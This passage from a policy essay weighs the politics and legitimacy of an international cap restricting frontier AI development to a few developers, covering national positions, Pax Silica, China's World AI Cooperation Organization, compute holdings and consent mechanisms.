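The United States sent working-level officials to Geneva, where they talked about AI adoption and economic growth. It has put more effort into Pax Silica, its own initiative to secure chip and mineral supplies, which had 24 signatories after a summit in June. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of a July meeting, participants said that many of those countries wanted reassurance about continued access to American models.

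China is building a rival institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese officials said they would help other countries develop their own AI, and contrasted this with an exclusive club. Accepting three places in a club of ten would then be awkward for China. Some participants at the July meeting thought the organisation was mostly for show. They noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and that commercial pressure was making Chinese developers less open with their models. If Chinese companies came to depend on selling their models, China might find a closed group more attractive.

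None of these governments proposed a closed group of developers or offered to stay outside one. The European and Canadian leaders came closest when they discussed access to American models under American leadership, but they are also trying to reduce their dependence on American technology. Henna Virkkunen, the EU official responsible for technological sovereignty, called the June cut-off "another wake-up call" for Europe. Kerry reports that about 46 countries are spending public money on some 135 sovereign AI projects. A government that is funding its own AI industry is unlikely to give up the right to develop frontier models without getting a lot in return.

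### Whose consent a cap would need

A cap could work with the agreement of relatively few governments. The United States and China have most of the leading developers and, according to the memo, about 90 per cent of the computing capacity. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply advanced chips, memory or the equipment to make them. Countries that host large data centres for foreign companies, such as the United Arab Emirates, would have to admit inspectors.

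Other rich countries would also have to agree or be pressured into complying. By the memo's count, the G7 countries other than the United States have 79,000 H100s. At the speed MIRI's researchers assume, these chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 15 days if they could all work together.

Many people would have a claim to be consulted before a cap could be called legitimate. In the United States, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president could make an agreement without the Senate, but the next president could abandon it just as easily, and the American public would have had little say in who controlled the permitted models.

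Supporters of a cap could argue that a country's consent is not needed to stop it from building dangerous AI, just as a factory's permission is not needed to stop it from poisoning a river. This is a reasonable defence of a ban that applies to everyone. Under a cap, however, ten developers would still expose the whole world to the danger, and they would keep the profits. The people they exposed would have a strong claim to a say in whether the ten could continue, and on what terms.

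Unanimous consent to a cap is unattainable. Even if each of the UN's 193 members had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would agree is only about 14 per cent. A General Assembly vote would be easier to win, but it gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same weight as India, with more than 1.4 billion.

Excluded countries might accept approval by a large majority as enough if they could change their minds later. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up much of their power to reconsider in 1995, when they extended it indefinitely. Excluded countries could insist that an AI cap expire after a fixed period, such as five years, unless most of them voted to renew it. The permitted developers would then have to keep persuading them that the cap was worth having.
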